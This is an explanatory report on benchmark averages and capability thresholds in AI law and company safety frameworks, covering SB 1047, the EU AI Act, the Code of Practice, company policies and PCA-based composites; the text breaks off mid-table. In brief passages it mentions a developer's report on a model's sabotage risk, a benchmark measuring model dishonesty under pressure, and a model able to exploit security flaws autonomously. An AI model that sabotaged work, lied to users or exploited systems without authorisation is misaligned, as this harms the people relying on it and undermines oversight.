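# Public benchmark averages as legal and safety-framework thresholds for AI capability

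## What benchmark averages and capability thresholds are

A benchmark average is a single number that summarizes an AI model's scores on several standard tests. Researchers and customers use these averages to compare models. Lawmakers and AI developers could also use them to decide which models should carry extra safety duties, by setting a threshold and imposing the duties on every model that scores above it. The average would then have legal or commercial force. Whether that is justified depends on how the average is produced and what the threshold is for.

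### From a test question to an average

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. One of them, MMLU-Pro, tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects and offers ten possible answers to each question. A fairly easy invented question in that style might ask how far a car travels while braking if it is moving at 20 metres per second and slows evenly to a stop in 4 seconds. The model receives the question with ten distances, labelled A to J, writes out some reasoning and ends with a letter. A program compares that letter with the correct one, which in this example is the letter for 40 metres. A model that answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 72 per cent.

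The percentage is meaningful only relative to its own test. A model that guessed at random would score about 10 per cent on a test with ten answer options per question and about 25 per cent on one with four, as in the older MMLU. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep even a flawless model below 100 per cent. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, prefer MMLU-Pro to MMLU because it has more answer options and better labels.

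Tests of practical work need other scoring rules. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model carries out 66 tasks through a computer's command line, and automatic checks decide whether each attempt passes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs every task three times, for a total of 198 attempts, and the score is the share that succeed. Business reports and slide decks have no such answer key, so for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 tasks of this kind, the company uses other AI models as judges. They check each submission against a list of requirements and compare rival submissions in pairs, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. To fit the rating into an average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which does not mean that the model answered a quarter of the questions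 correctly.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores. To rank models across several benchmarks, the people who run leaderboards usually combine each model's scores into one number, a benchmark average, using a plain mean, a weighted mean or a statistical model. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted mean of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Sebastian Raschka's public gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Their mean is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0; differences this small come from rounding and later revisions to the Elo ratings. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, although its score would be twice as high in science and much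 lower in knowledge work.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a different kind of composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Few models have been tested on all of them, so a simple average would favour models tested mainly on the easy ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that have been tested on more than one. If the same models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, then B is harder, and a good result on B counts for more. The resulting scale has no natural zero or maximum, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. It states that a value on its own is meaningless, but that differences between models are meaningful. A legal threshold on such a scale would have to be defined by reference to an existing model.

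Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their own composite with regulators in mind. Their worked example covers more than thirty models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (a mathematics test), and HumanEval (a programming test). The simplest version weights the four benchmarks equally. None of them is in the current Artificial Analysis index, which suggests that the tests change quickly.

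A single number is tempting because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Even for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. This is good evidence that the benchmarks have something in common, and Epoch AI gives it as the reason for having an index. But the correlations are well below 1, so the order of the models still changes from test to test.

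### Capability thresholds and triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a developer's own policy imposes extra duties. The idea is most familiar from developer safety frameworks, in which AI companies publish which capabilities require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an association of leading developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Without safeguards, such a system may pose a risk that society should not accept.

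Nobody can observe an ability of that kind directly, so a rule needs a trigger. This is a measurable fact, such as a test score or an amount of computation, that determines whether the rule's duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules in many fields of regulation compare some quantity with a fixed value and apply closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for instance, face heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point on whatever scale regulators can measure. They still regard thresholds as necessary, though imperfect.

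Reaching a capability threshold triggers different duties under different rules. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with "indicators and benchmarks". Its provider then takes on obligations that other providers do not have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the company commits to having safeguards in place during development as well.

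In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met the framework's upper level, the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. By the company's assessment, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already revising the framework by then, as Axios had reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

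Crossing a capability threshold usually triggers a procedure and seldom a ban. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the "if-then" structure that company frameworks tend to have: if a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, then the developer must add safeguards and decide, against a separate standard, whether the model with its safeguards is fit for release or further training. A benchmark average could at most help establish whether the model has such an ability, since it does not measure how well the safeguards work.

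### Why a public average makes an attractive trigger

The most obvious attraction of public benchmarks is that they can be cheap and quick to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000 through a public interface, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. Developers typically run the well-known tests anyway because they use the results to advertise. Judging a dangerous capability directly is more complicated than reading a percentage from a public test. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than the company would like. To avoid relying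 on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Outsiders with access to the model can also repeat a public test and check the score the developer reported. Bommasani and colleagues attach some importance to this because experience with an earlier AI rule in New York suggests that a policy may have little effect when the regulated companies alone decide whether it covers them. Because the tasks are the same for every model, a regulator can compare models from different developers, provided they were all tested under the same conditions.

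Another attraction of benchmark averages is that they record what a model did on tests. The main alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which most AI-specific thresholds so far have used. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues also point out that ability can depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

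A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists. A threshold based on a public benchmark average therefore suits duties that begin once there is a model to test. Bommasani and colleagues argue that triggers based on test results come too late for some other duties. They say it makes little sense to require a developer to handle its training data in a certain way if it learns only afterwards that the requirement applied.

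### Screening, certifying and two ways of being wrong

Much of the disagreement over benchmark triggers goes away once it is clear what the score is for. It can be used to screen models for closer study or to certify that a model has or lacks a capability. A cheap, rough measure may be good enough for screening but unfit for certifying, just as a school eye test can be reason to send a child to an optician but not grounds for a prescription.

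Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a companion report for the Joint Research Centre, recommend that regulators reserve the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that meet a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. Hobbhahn and colleagues apply similar screening to the benchmarks themselves. In their scheme, a developer first runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65 per cent is not tested further. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 per cent respectively. Only models that pass this stage take the other tests and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative, and a regulator would set its own.

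Screening with a threshold leads to a second look only at models that score above it, so mistakes about those models can still be caught. A model that scores below the threshold is in effect certified as lacking the capability on the basis of one inexpensive test. A regulator who wants only to screen must therefore set the threshold low enough that a dangerous model is unlikely to fall below it.

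A rule can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum describes both errors for fixed training-compute thresholds, which may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Any proxy for what a rule is meant to regulate, including a test score, can lead to the same errors.

Suppose that 100 models exist and five of them have the dangerous ability. A threshold on the benchmark average catches four of those five, along with ten of the 95 harmless models. If the threshold serves as a screen, all fourteen go on to closer tests, which clear the ten harmless models after some delay, but one dangerous model is missed. If it serves as a certificate, ten developers take on the full duties unnecessarily, and the missed model appears to have been certified as safe. Lowering the threshold enough to catch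 all five dangerous models would also catch thirty harmless ones. This may be worthwhile for a screen, since it adds twenty-one examinations. For a certificate, it would impose duties on thirty developers who do not need them, six for every one who does.

The two mistakes harm different people. When a rule covers a harmless model, the developer pays for compliance and faces delays, its customers wait, and the regulator uses scarce expert time on the wrong case. The burden is greater for a small company than for a large one. When a rule leaves out a dangerous model, the developer saves the expense of safeguards, at least until something goes wrong, and the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of an attack. Developers can therefore be expected to notice and protest the first mistake far more reliably than the public will notice the second, so a regulator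 who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to raise it.

A model is tested on tasks, its scores are averaged, and the average is compared with a threshold to decide whether legal duties apply. For example, an imaginary model that scores 72 on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA-diamond, 60 on MATH level 5 and 86 on HumanEval averages 67.0 across Hobbhahn and colleagues' four benchmarks, weighted equally. Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at the average of an existing reference model, 67.5, and applies the duties to every model that matches or exceeds it. The imaginary model is exempt, but if it scored 52 instead of 50 on GPQA-diamond, its average would be exactly 67.5 and its developer would have to meet all the duties. The average doesn't show whether those two points came from a more capable model, a lucky run, a better prompt or a few questions that had appeared in the training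 data.

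## Laws and company policies that refer to benchmark scores

The imaginary regulator at the end of the previous section averaged four scores and imposed duties on every model that reached 67.5. Real rules are seldom so definite. Most legislators and companies that have written benchmarks into their rules either named no test or compared models one test at a time. Several used low scores to exempt developers from duties, rather than high scores to impose them. California came close to making general test performance a legal trigger in a 2024 bill, but the bill's author dropped the idea within four months.

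### California's Senate Bill 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was meant to prevent AI models from helping anyone cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also dealt with models that might commit crimes on their own. Its duties applied to developers of a "covered model", a term whose definition contained the benchmark clause.

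The original text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations or was expected to have "similar performance on benchmarks commonly used to quantify the performance" of state-of-the-art models. It also covered any model that fell short on one particular benchmark but was otherwise of similar general capability. The bill specified no benchmark or score, and left the choice to industry best practice and standard-setting organisations.

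Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, include a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specifying which tests would rule out a hazardous capability. Under the March version of the bill, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

The bill included the benchmark clause because training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, and a rule based on compute alone would no longer cover the result. In its analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that compute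 would soon be an insufficient measure and that the bill needed a second one to keep powerful models covered.

By then Wiener had reworded it. The new version, which also appears in the April text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The comparison was to use benchmarks of "general performance". The reference to 2024 fixed the threshold at the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve that year, however good later models became.

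Nobody was known to have built such a model, however. Wiener told the committee that the largest training runs so far had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The duties also began before training, so a developer planning a smaller model had to estimate scores that nobody could yet measure, both for its own model and for the hypothetical one.

Wiener argued that such estimates were possible. He told the committee that the average performance of models is predictably related to the compute used to train them, while performance on any individual task is less predictable. This is a reason to use an average, since surprises on single tasks partly cancel out. The phrase "general performance" could have included an average, but no version of the clause mentioned one or explained how to combine scores.

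#### The exemption for weaker models

The bill also let a developer claim an exemption from duties before training a model if the model would perform worse than a suitable reference model on all the relevant benchmarks. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had an exemption. The developer had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

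The bill's test is much stricter than comparing averages. Suppose the imaginary model from earlier, which scores 72 on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA-diamond, 60 on MATH level 5 and 86 on HumanEval, is compared with an exempt model that scores 70, 52, 62 and 86. The new model has the lower average, 67.0 against 67.5, but it would still fail the test because it scores higher on MMLU-Pro and no lower on HumanEval.

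Every benchmark added to the list makes the exemption harder to get. If two models are equally able and their scores differ only by luck, the new model has about a 1 in 2 chance of scoring lower on any given test, about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring lower on all of four tests, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower on all of ten. Since the bill didn't fix the list, a developer couldn't know how strict the exemption was.

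The April version added the condition that the model also have no greater general capability than the reference model. Without this condition, a developer might have claimed the exemption for a model that did badly on the usual tests but was more capable in other ways. The condition also weakened the claim that the exemption rested on measurement, because somebody would have to judge general capability by other means. A developer that had claimed the exemption mistakenly but in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other duties.

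#### The objections

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the definition. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the coalition said there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because smaller or weaker models can pose greater risks than larger and stronger ones.

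The complaint about certainty was well founded, and the committee shared it, asking in its analysis who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used". Wiener promised to clarify the definition. Two honest developers could have chosen different tests and reached opposite conclusions about the same model, which is hard to defend in a law that required one of the resulting certificates to be made under penalty of perjury.

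The prediction of obsolescence is less convincing against this clause. The Senate committee presented the clause as a remedy for the compute figure becoming obsolete, and a standard fixed at the level of 2024 would have covered more and more models as capable ones became cheaper to build. Other critics worried about this growing coverage. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, reports that they feared the law would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability, even ones that scored worse on any given benchmark.

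Whether such growth is a fault depends on how dangerous the 2024 level of ability turns out to be. If a model at that level can help someone build a weapon, it can do so whether it cost $100 million or $1 million to train, and a law that covers only the expensive model leaves out an equally dangerous one. If models at that level are harmless, the clause would have burdened ever smaller companies with no safety benefit. The exemption was supposed to address this by letting developers of weaker models rely on the finding once one developer had shown a strong model to be safe. But the first developer had to establish that safety, and the other models had to score lower on every test.

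#### How the benchmarks disappeared

In June 2024 Wiener removed the clause on similar performance. He kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState described the change as a response to the concern about smaller developers, and noted that supporters of regulation said it weakened the bill's intent and shortened its useful life.

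*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected that the new version covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute figure and a cost figure. The old version covered a model that met either the compute test or a performance test, so it reached further as methods improved. Under the new version, a model has to be ever larger to be covered, because $100 million buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. Mowshowitz expected this to begin within the year and cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations might cost only $70 million. The objection is right about the direction of the change, but Mowshowitz conceded that the practical effect might be small, since the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million and most others would have qualified for the exemption.

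The exemption, which relied on developers' judgement about benchmarks, was removed next. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed eliminating it along with other changes. The committee still thought the definition would need updating, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. It therefore proposed letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute figures by regulation from 2027, while keeping the $100 million figure.

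Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a comparison by the Institute for Law & AI, studies two versions of the bill's definition as separate attempts. California's legislators later returned to the subject with SB 53, which they also narrowed in response to opposition. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes.

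### Two proposals with a fixed score

Advocacy groups have been more willing than legislators to set thresholds using a specific benchmark score. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation founded in 2023, proposed a federal authority to license frontier AI development. Under its proposal, a model counted as frontier AI if it scored 70 per cent on MMLU or met any one of several other criteria, which concerned the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the cost of training.

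The Center for AI Policy set its threshold just above the score of Llama 2, then the best model that anyone could download, which scored 68.9 per cent. The Center's representative explained the choice in the discussion under *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, the group's announcement on the forum LessWrong. The representative argued that there was little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead, but that a stronger model might plausibly serve as a starting point for something dangerous. The Center called this a deliberately broad legal definition and thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe.

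Critics replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent. Hobbyists and small teams had closed the 1.1-point gap by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Others pointed out that 70 per cent was about the level of ChatGPT 3.5, which was very far from posing a catastrophic risk, and that GPT-4 could reach 89 per cent with careful prompting and allowance for errors in the test. One critic predicted that an authority with such broad powers would receive thousands of requests and would either become an intrusive nuisance or approve everything without reviewing it.

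The Center had a better case for using a reference model than for fixing the threshold at 70 per cent. A regulator can sensibly ask what a new model adds to those already freely available, and comparing it with a reference model gives a definite answer. But that answer changes each time someone releases a better open model, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Center recognized this and said that the threshold could be higher by the time a law passed. One commenter suggested a more durable arrangement in which an agency would set the threshold each year as a percentage of the best current performance. The group dropped the criterion for training data after the criticism.

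PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a worldwide pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its treaty proposal defines such systems by three alternative limits: 10^12 parameters, 10^25 operations of training compute, or an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so this threshold is also a reference model's rounded score. Because both groups relied on a single test, a developer could have crossed either benchmark threshold by improving only on multiple-choice questions. A model that excelled at programming but not at those questions would have stayed below both.

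### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which is in force, gives benchmarks a firmer role but specifies no scores. Under Article 51(1)(a), benchmarks can help to show that a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as abilities that "match or exceed" what the best general-purpose models have shown. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so in practice a developer can find out whether its model is covered without running any tests.

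*Recital 111* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, states that the compute threshold should change over time and "should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability". A recital is an introductory passage that guides the interpretation of a law but imposes no duties itself. This one adds that the tests should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A benchmark average might predict generality, since it summarises performance across subjects, but fail to predict systemic risk.

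Benchmarks also count under Annex XIII, which lists what the European Commission must take into account when deciding whether to designate an individual model as having systemic risk. The Commission can do this even if the model used less compute than the threshold. The list includes benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of business and other users. The Commission weighs these together, so a high score can contribute to a designation but doesn't decide it alone. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider its model's designation.

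A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), but may argue that the model nevertheless does not present systemic risks. The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under an existing law. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose what such a test could look like.

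SB 1047 fixed California's standard at the technology of 2024, while the European standard in Article 3(64) moves with the best models. Read literally, the European definition covers a model that equals today's leaders, but an identical model released a year later might fall short because the leaders had improved, even though it could do just as much harm. While models are improving, no single threshold can both keep the number of regulated developers small, as a moving standard does, and keep the level of ability that triggers regulation constant, as a fixed one does.

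The moving standard makes most sense if the main worry is unknown dangers, since nobody has experience with the most advanced models. The fixed standard is better for a known danger, such as help with making a particular pathogen. The AI Act combines its moving definition with a compute threshold that stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

### Scores that reduce duties under the European Code of Practice

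The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2.2 of its safety and security chapter allows a signatory to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk.

One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all light-weight benchmarks (those that are quick and inexpensive to run) relevant to that risk. The signatory must also have no reason to foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm, and must know of no difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have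 gone through the code's full risk assessment process.

A signatory that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to the model for the same risk afterwards. It must still identify the risks and run the comparison. The signatory carries out the measurements, but the regulator can examine the reasoning in the report that the code requires on each model.

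This exemption resembles the one in SB 1047 but fixes some of its defects. The developer tests an existing model, whereas SB 1047 would have had it forecast the scores. A model can also qualify if its scores equal those of the model it is compared with. The benchmarks must be relevant to the risk in question, so a higher geometry score doesn't prevent a model from being exempted from external testing on biological weapons. However, the appendix does not give a number for "negligible", and a company that wants to avoid external evaluation has a reason to interpret the word generously.

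Whether the newcomer in the imaginary pair of models qualifies depends on that reading. Suppose, unrealistically, that the four general tests were the relevant ones. The newcomer scores 72 on MMLU-Pro and the reference model scores 70, so the newcomer qualifies only if two points are negligible. It scores two points lower than the reference model on both GPQA-diamond and MATH, but that would not help, because under this rule, unlike in an average, a low score on one test cannot offset a high score on another.

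### Company policies

Companies use benchmarks in their policies mainly to decide when to start more careful testing. Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, published the clearest example in 2024. Its AGI Readiness Policy used LiveCodeBench, a programming test whose maintainers keep adding new problems, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Magic committed that if one of its models scored above 50 per cent at the end of a training run, the company would put a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before substantial further development or public release.

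The policy assumed that Magic was behind the leading developers, and that a model weaker than those already in public use was unlikely to introduce a new danger. It treated a score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench as a sign that the company was catching up. Under a second trigger, Magic would run private benchmarks on its own models and the best public ones, and treat a significant lead as evidence that its models might have new capabilities. Magic measured both triggers itself. The public one is easy for outsiders to understand, but the private one is harder to satisfy by training for a known test.

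A trigger of this kind takes little effort to apply and, for a specialised company, measures the ability most likely to matter. Its weakness is that the threshold is fixed. The leading models of 2024 quickly passed 50 per cent, after which reaching that score no longer indicated that a model was near the frontier. For Magic, this error was on the safe side, because it would have led the company to run the evaluations earlier.

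Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) has a similar two-stage structure but no published numerical threshold. The company first tests its most advanced models for what it calls leading indicators, using benchmarks of general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, software engineering, and autonomy, planning and tool use. A model that shows frontier performance then gets a deeper assessment of specific dangerous capabilities. Microsoft decides what counts as frontier performance, and the framework gives no formula for combining the indicators, so an outsider who knew all the scores could not be sure whether a model would get the deeper assessment.

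xAI did publish numbers, but they serve a different purpose. The August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things such as chemical or biological weapons. It also required a rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. These are conditions for deployment, and they concern how a model behaves once its safeguards are in place. A very capable model could meet both, and a weak model could fail both. They are therefore not capability thresholds in the sense used here, although they do show that a company can commit itself in public to a named test and a number.

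Several of these policies treat the frontier as a position relative to other models. When four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that only equals the best existing one, which the AI Act's "match or exceed" would include. A model would also stop being a frontier model as soon as a better one appeared. This may suit an association describing its field of interest, but it would be awkward as a legal trigger, because a developer's duties could end when a competitor released a stronger model.

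### How the rules compare scores

The table arranges these cases by the kind of comparison they make and by what a score does to the developer's duties.

| Rule or proposal | Comparison | Test and number named? | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, covered models (2024, removed) | General performance against a hypothetical 2024 model | Neither | High performance imposes duties |
| SB 1047, exemption (2024, removed) | Every benchmark, one by one, against a reference model | Neither | Low scores lift duties |
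| Center for AI Policy (2023 proposal) | One test against a fixed score | MMLU, 70% | High score brings a model under licensing |
| PauseAI (proposal) | One test against a fixed score | MMLU, 86% | High expected score prevents training |
| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Capabilities against the most advanced models | Neither | High performance can impose duties |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 2.2 | Every relevant benchmark, one by one, against a reference model | Neither | Low scores help to lift duties |
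| Magic (2024) | One public test against a fixed score; private tests against other models | LiveCodeBench, 50% | High score leads to further testing |
| Microsoft (2025) | Several indicators, with no formula | Neither | High performance leads to further testing |
| xAI (August 2025) | Behaviour tests against fixed rates | MASK, below 50%; restricted queries, below 5% | High rate prevents deployment |

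None of the nine laws and policies uses an average of benchmark scores. The two provisions that could most easily accommodate an average are SB 1047's clause on general performance, which never became law, and Article 51 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission choose the method. Rules that name a test and a threshold score apply the threshold to that test alone.

Whether a rule excuses developers from duties or imposes duties on them partly explains this. A developer seeking an exemption must show that its model is no more dangerous than another, and one unexpectedly high score is enough to cast doubt on that. Comparing each score separately preserves this warning, while an average could hide it behind poor results elsewhere. For a rule that imposes duties, separate comparisons can be too sensitive. If exceeding a reference model on any one test were enough to trigger the duties, a long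 list of tests would bring almost every new model under the rule. An average is more useful there because a model has to do well overall to exceed the threshold. But an average can serve as a legal trigger only if the rule also specifies which tests count, how much weight each one has and what happens when a score is missing.

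## How many test scores become one number with a line drawn on it

The simplest rule is the plain mean, which gives every test the same weight. For k tests with scores x1 to xk, it is (x1 + x2 + … + xk) / k, so the imaginary model with scores of 72, 50, 60 and 86 gets 268 / 4 = 67.0. Anyone can check this calculation, which matters in a legal rule. But equal weighting is still a choice, because a point is harder to gain on some tests than on others. Guessing raises a score more on GPQA-diamond, which has four answer options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has ten, and it doesn't help on HumanEval, which requires a working program.

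A rescaled mean corrects for this by converting each score before averaging:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the guessing rate as the floor and 100 as the ceiling, the imaginary model's 72 on MMLU-Pro becomes 68.9 and its 50 on GPQA-diamond becomes 33.3. The other two scores stay the same, and the mean falls to 62.1. Each extra point on GPQA-diamond now adds 1.33 rescaled points, so rescaling has implicitly changed the weights. Some analysts use the worst and best models tested as the floor and ceiling. The weights then depend on which models they tested, and change whenever a better model appears.

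### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) derives the weights from the scores themselves. If a researcher plots models' scores on two tests, one on each axis, the points usually form a long cloud that runs from models weak on both tests to models strong on both. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. It does the same with four tests or forty, which are too many axes to draw on a chart.

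The calculation starts by putting the tests on a common footing. From each score it subtracts the average of all models on that test, m, and divides the result by the standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the models' scores are spread. It then looks for the weights, w, that make the models' totals differ as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A model's score on this first principal component is

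w1 × (x1 − m1) / s1 + w2 × (x2 − m2) / s2 + …

and so on for every test. An average model scores zero.

Analysts report the share of the variance, or variation between models, that the component captures. This share would be about 25 per cent for four unrelated tests and 100 per cent for four perfectly correlated ones. For k tests in which every pair has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

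PCA gives more weight to tests whose scores move with the others, regardless of how much each test matters. If a regulator included a test of knowledge about pathogens and its scores didn't move with the rest, PCA would give it a low weight even if it was the test the regulator cared about most.

### The Joint Research Centre proposal

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose using PCA to decide whether a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that the EU's AI Act refers to. The method comes from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that three components explained 97 per cent of the variance in language models' benchmark results.

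Hobbhahn and colleagues begin with criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted, which a regulator could judge by whether it has more than 100 citations or companies use it to compare leading models. It should measure general capabilities or cover a skill the other tests miss. Its questions should be public if developers are to test their own models, although the regulator may keep a hidden set to check the results. It should also be affordable, and if the full test is too expensive, the regulator should specify a subset.

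The benchmark must also not be saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. HumanEval is not saturated under this strict definition, because the three best scores in their data are 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9, but they think it plausible that the test no longer distinguishes between leading models. They would let the regulator lower a benchmark's ceiling if some of its reference answers are wrong.

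The suggested set has six benchmarks: the familiar four, plus subsets of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, and MLE-bench, in which it carries out machine-learning projects. The worked example leaves out both, so it does not test a model acting as an agent over many steps.

For the example, the researchers ran four benchmarks on 33 models. The table below gives the 14 highest-ranked models and DeepSeek-R1, which came 31st. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the first principal component.

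| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Plain mean | PCA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 84.4 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 2.792 |
| o1-mini | 73.9 | 59.6 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 78.9 | 2.525 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 73.7 | 2.099 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 1.827 |
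| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 1.779 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 1.337 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o (reference)** | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 63.8 | 0.993 |
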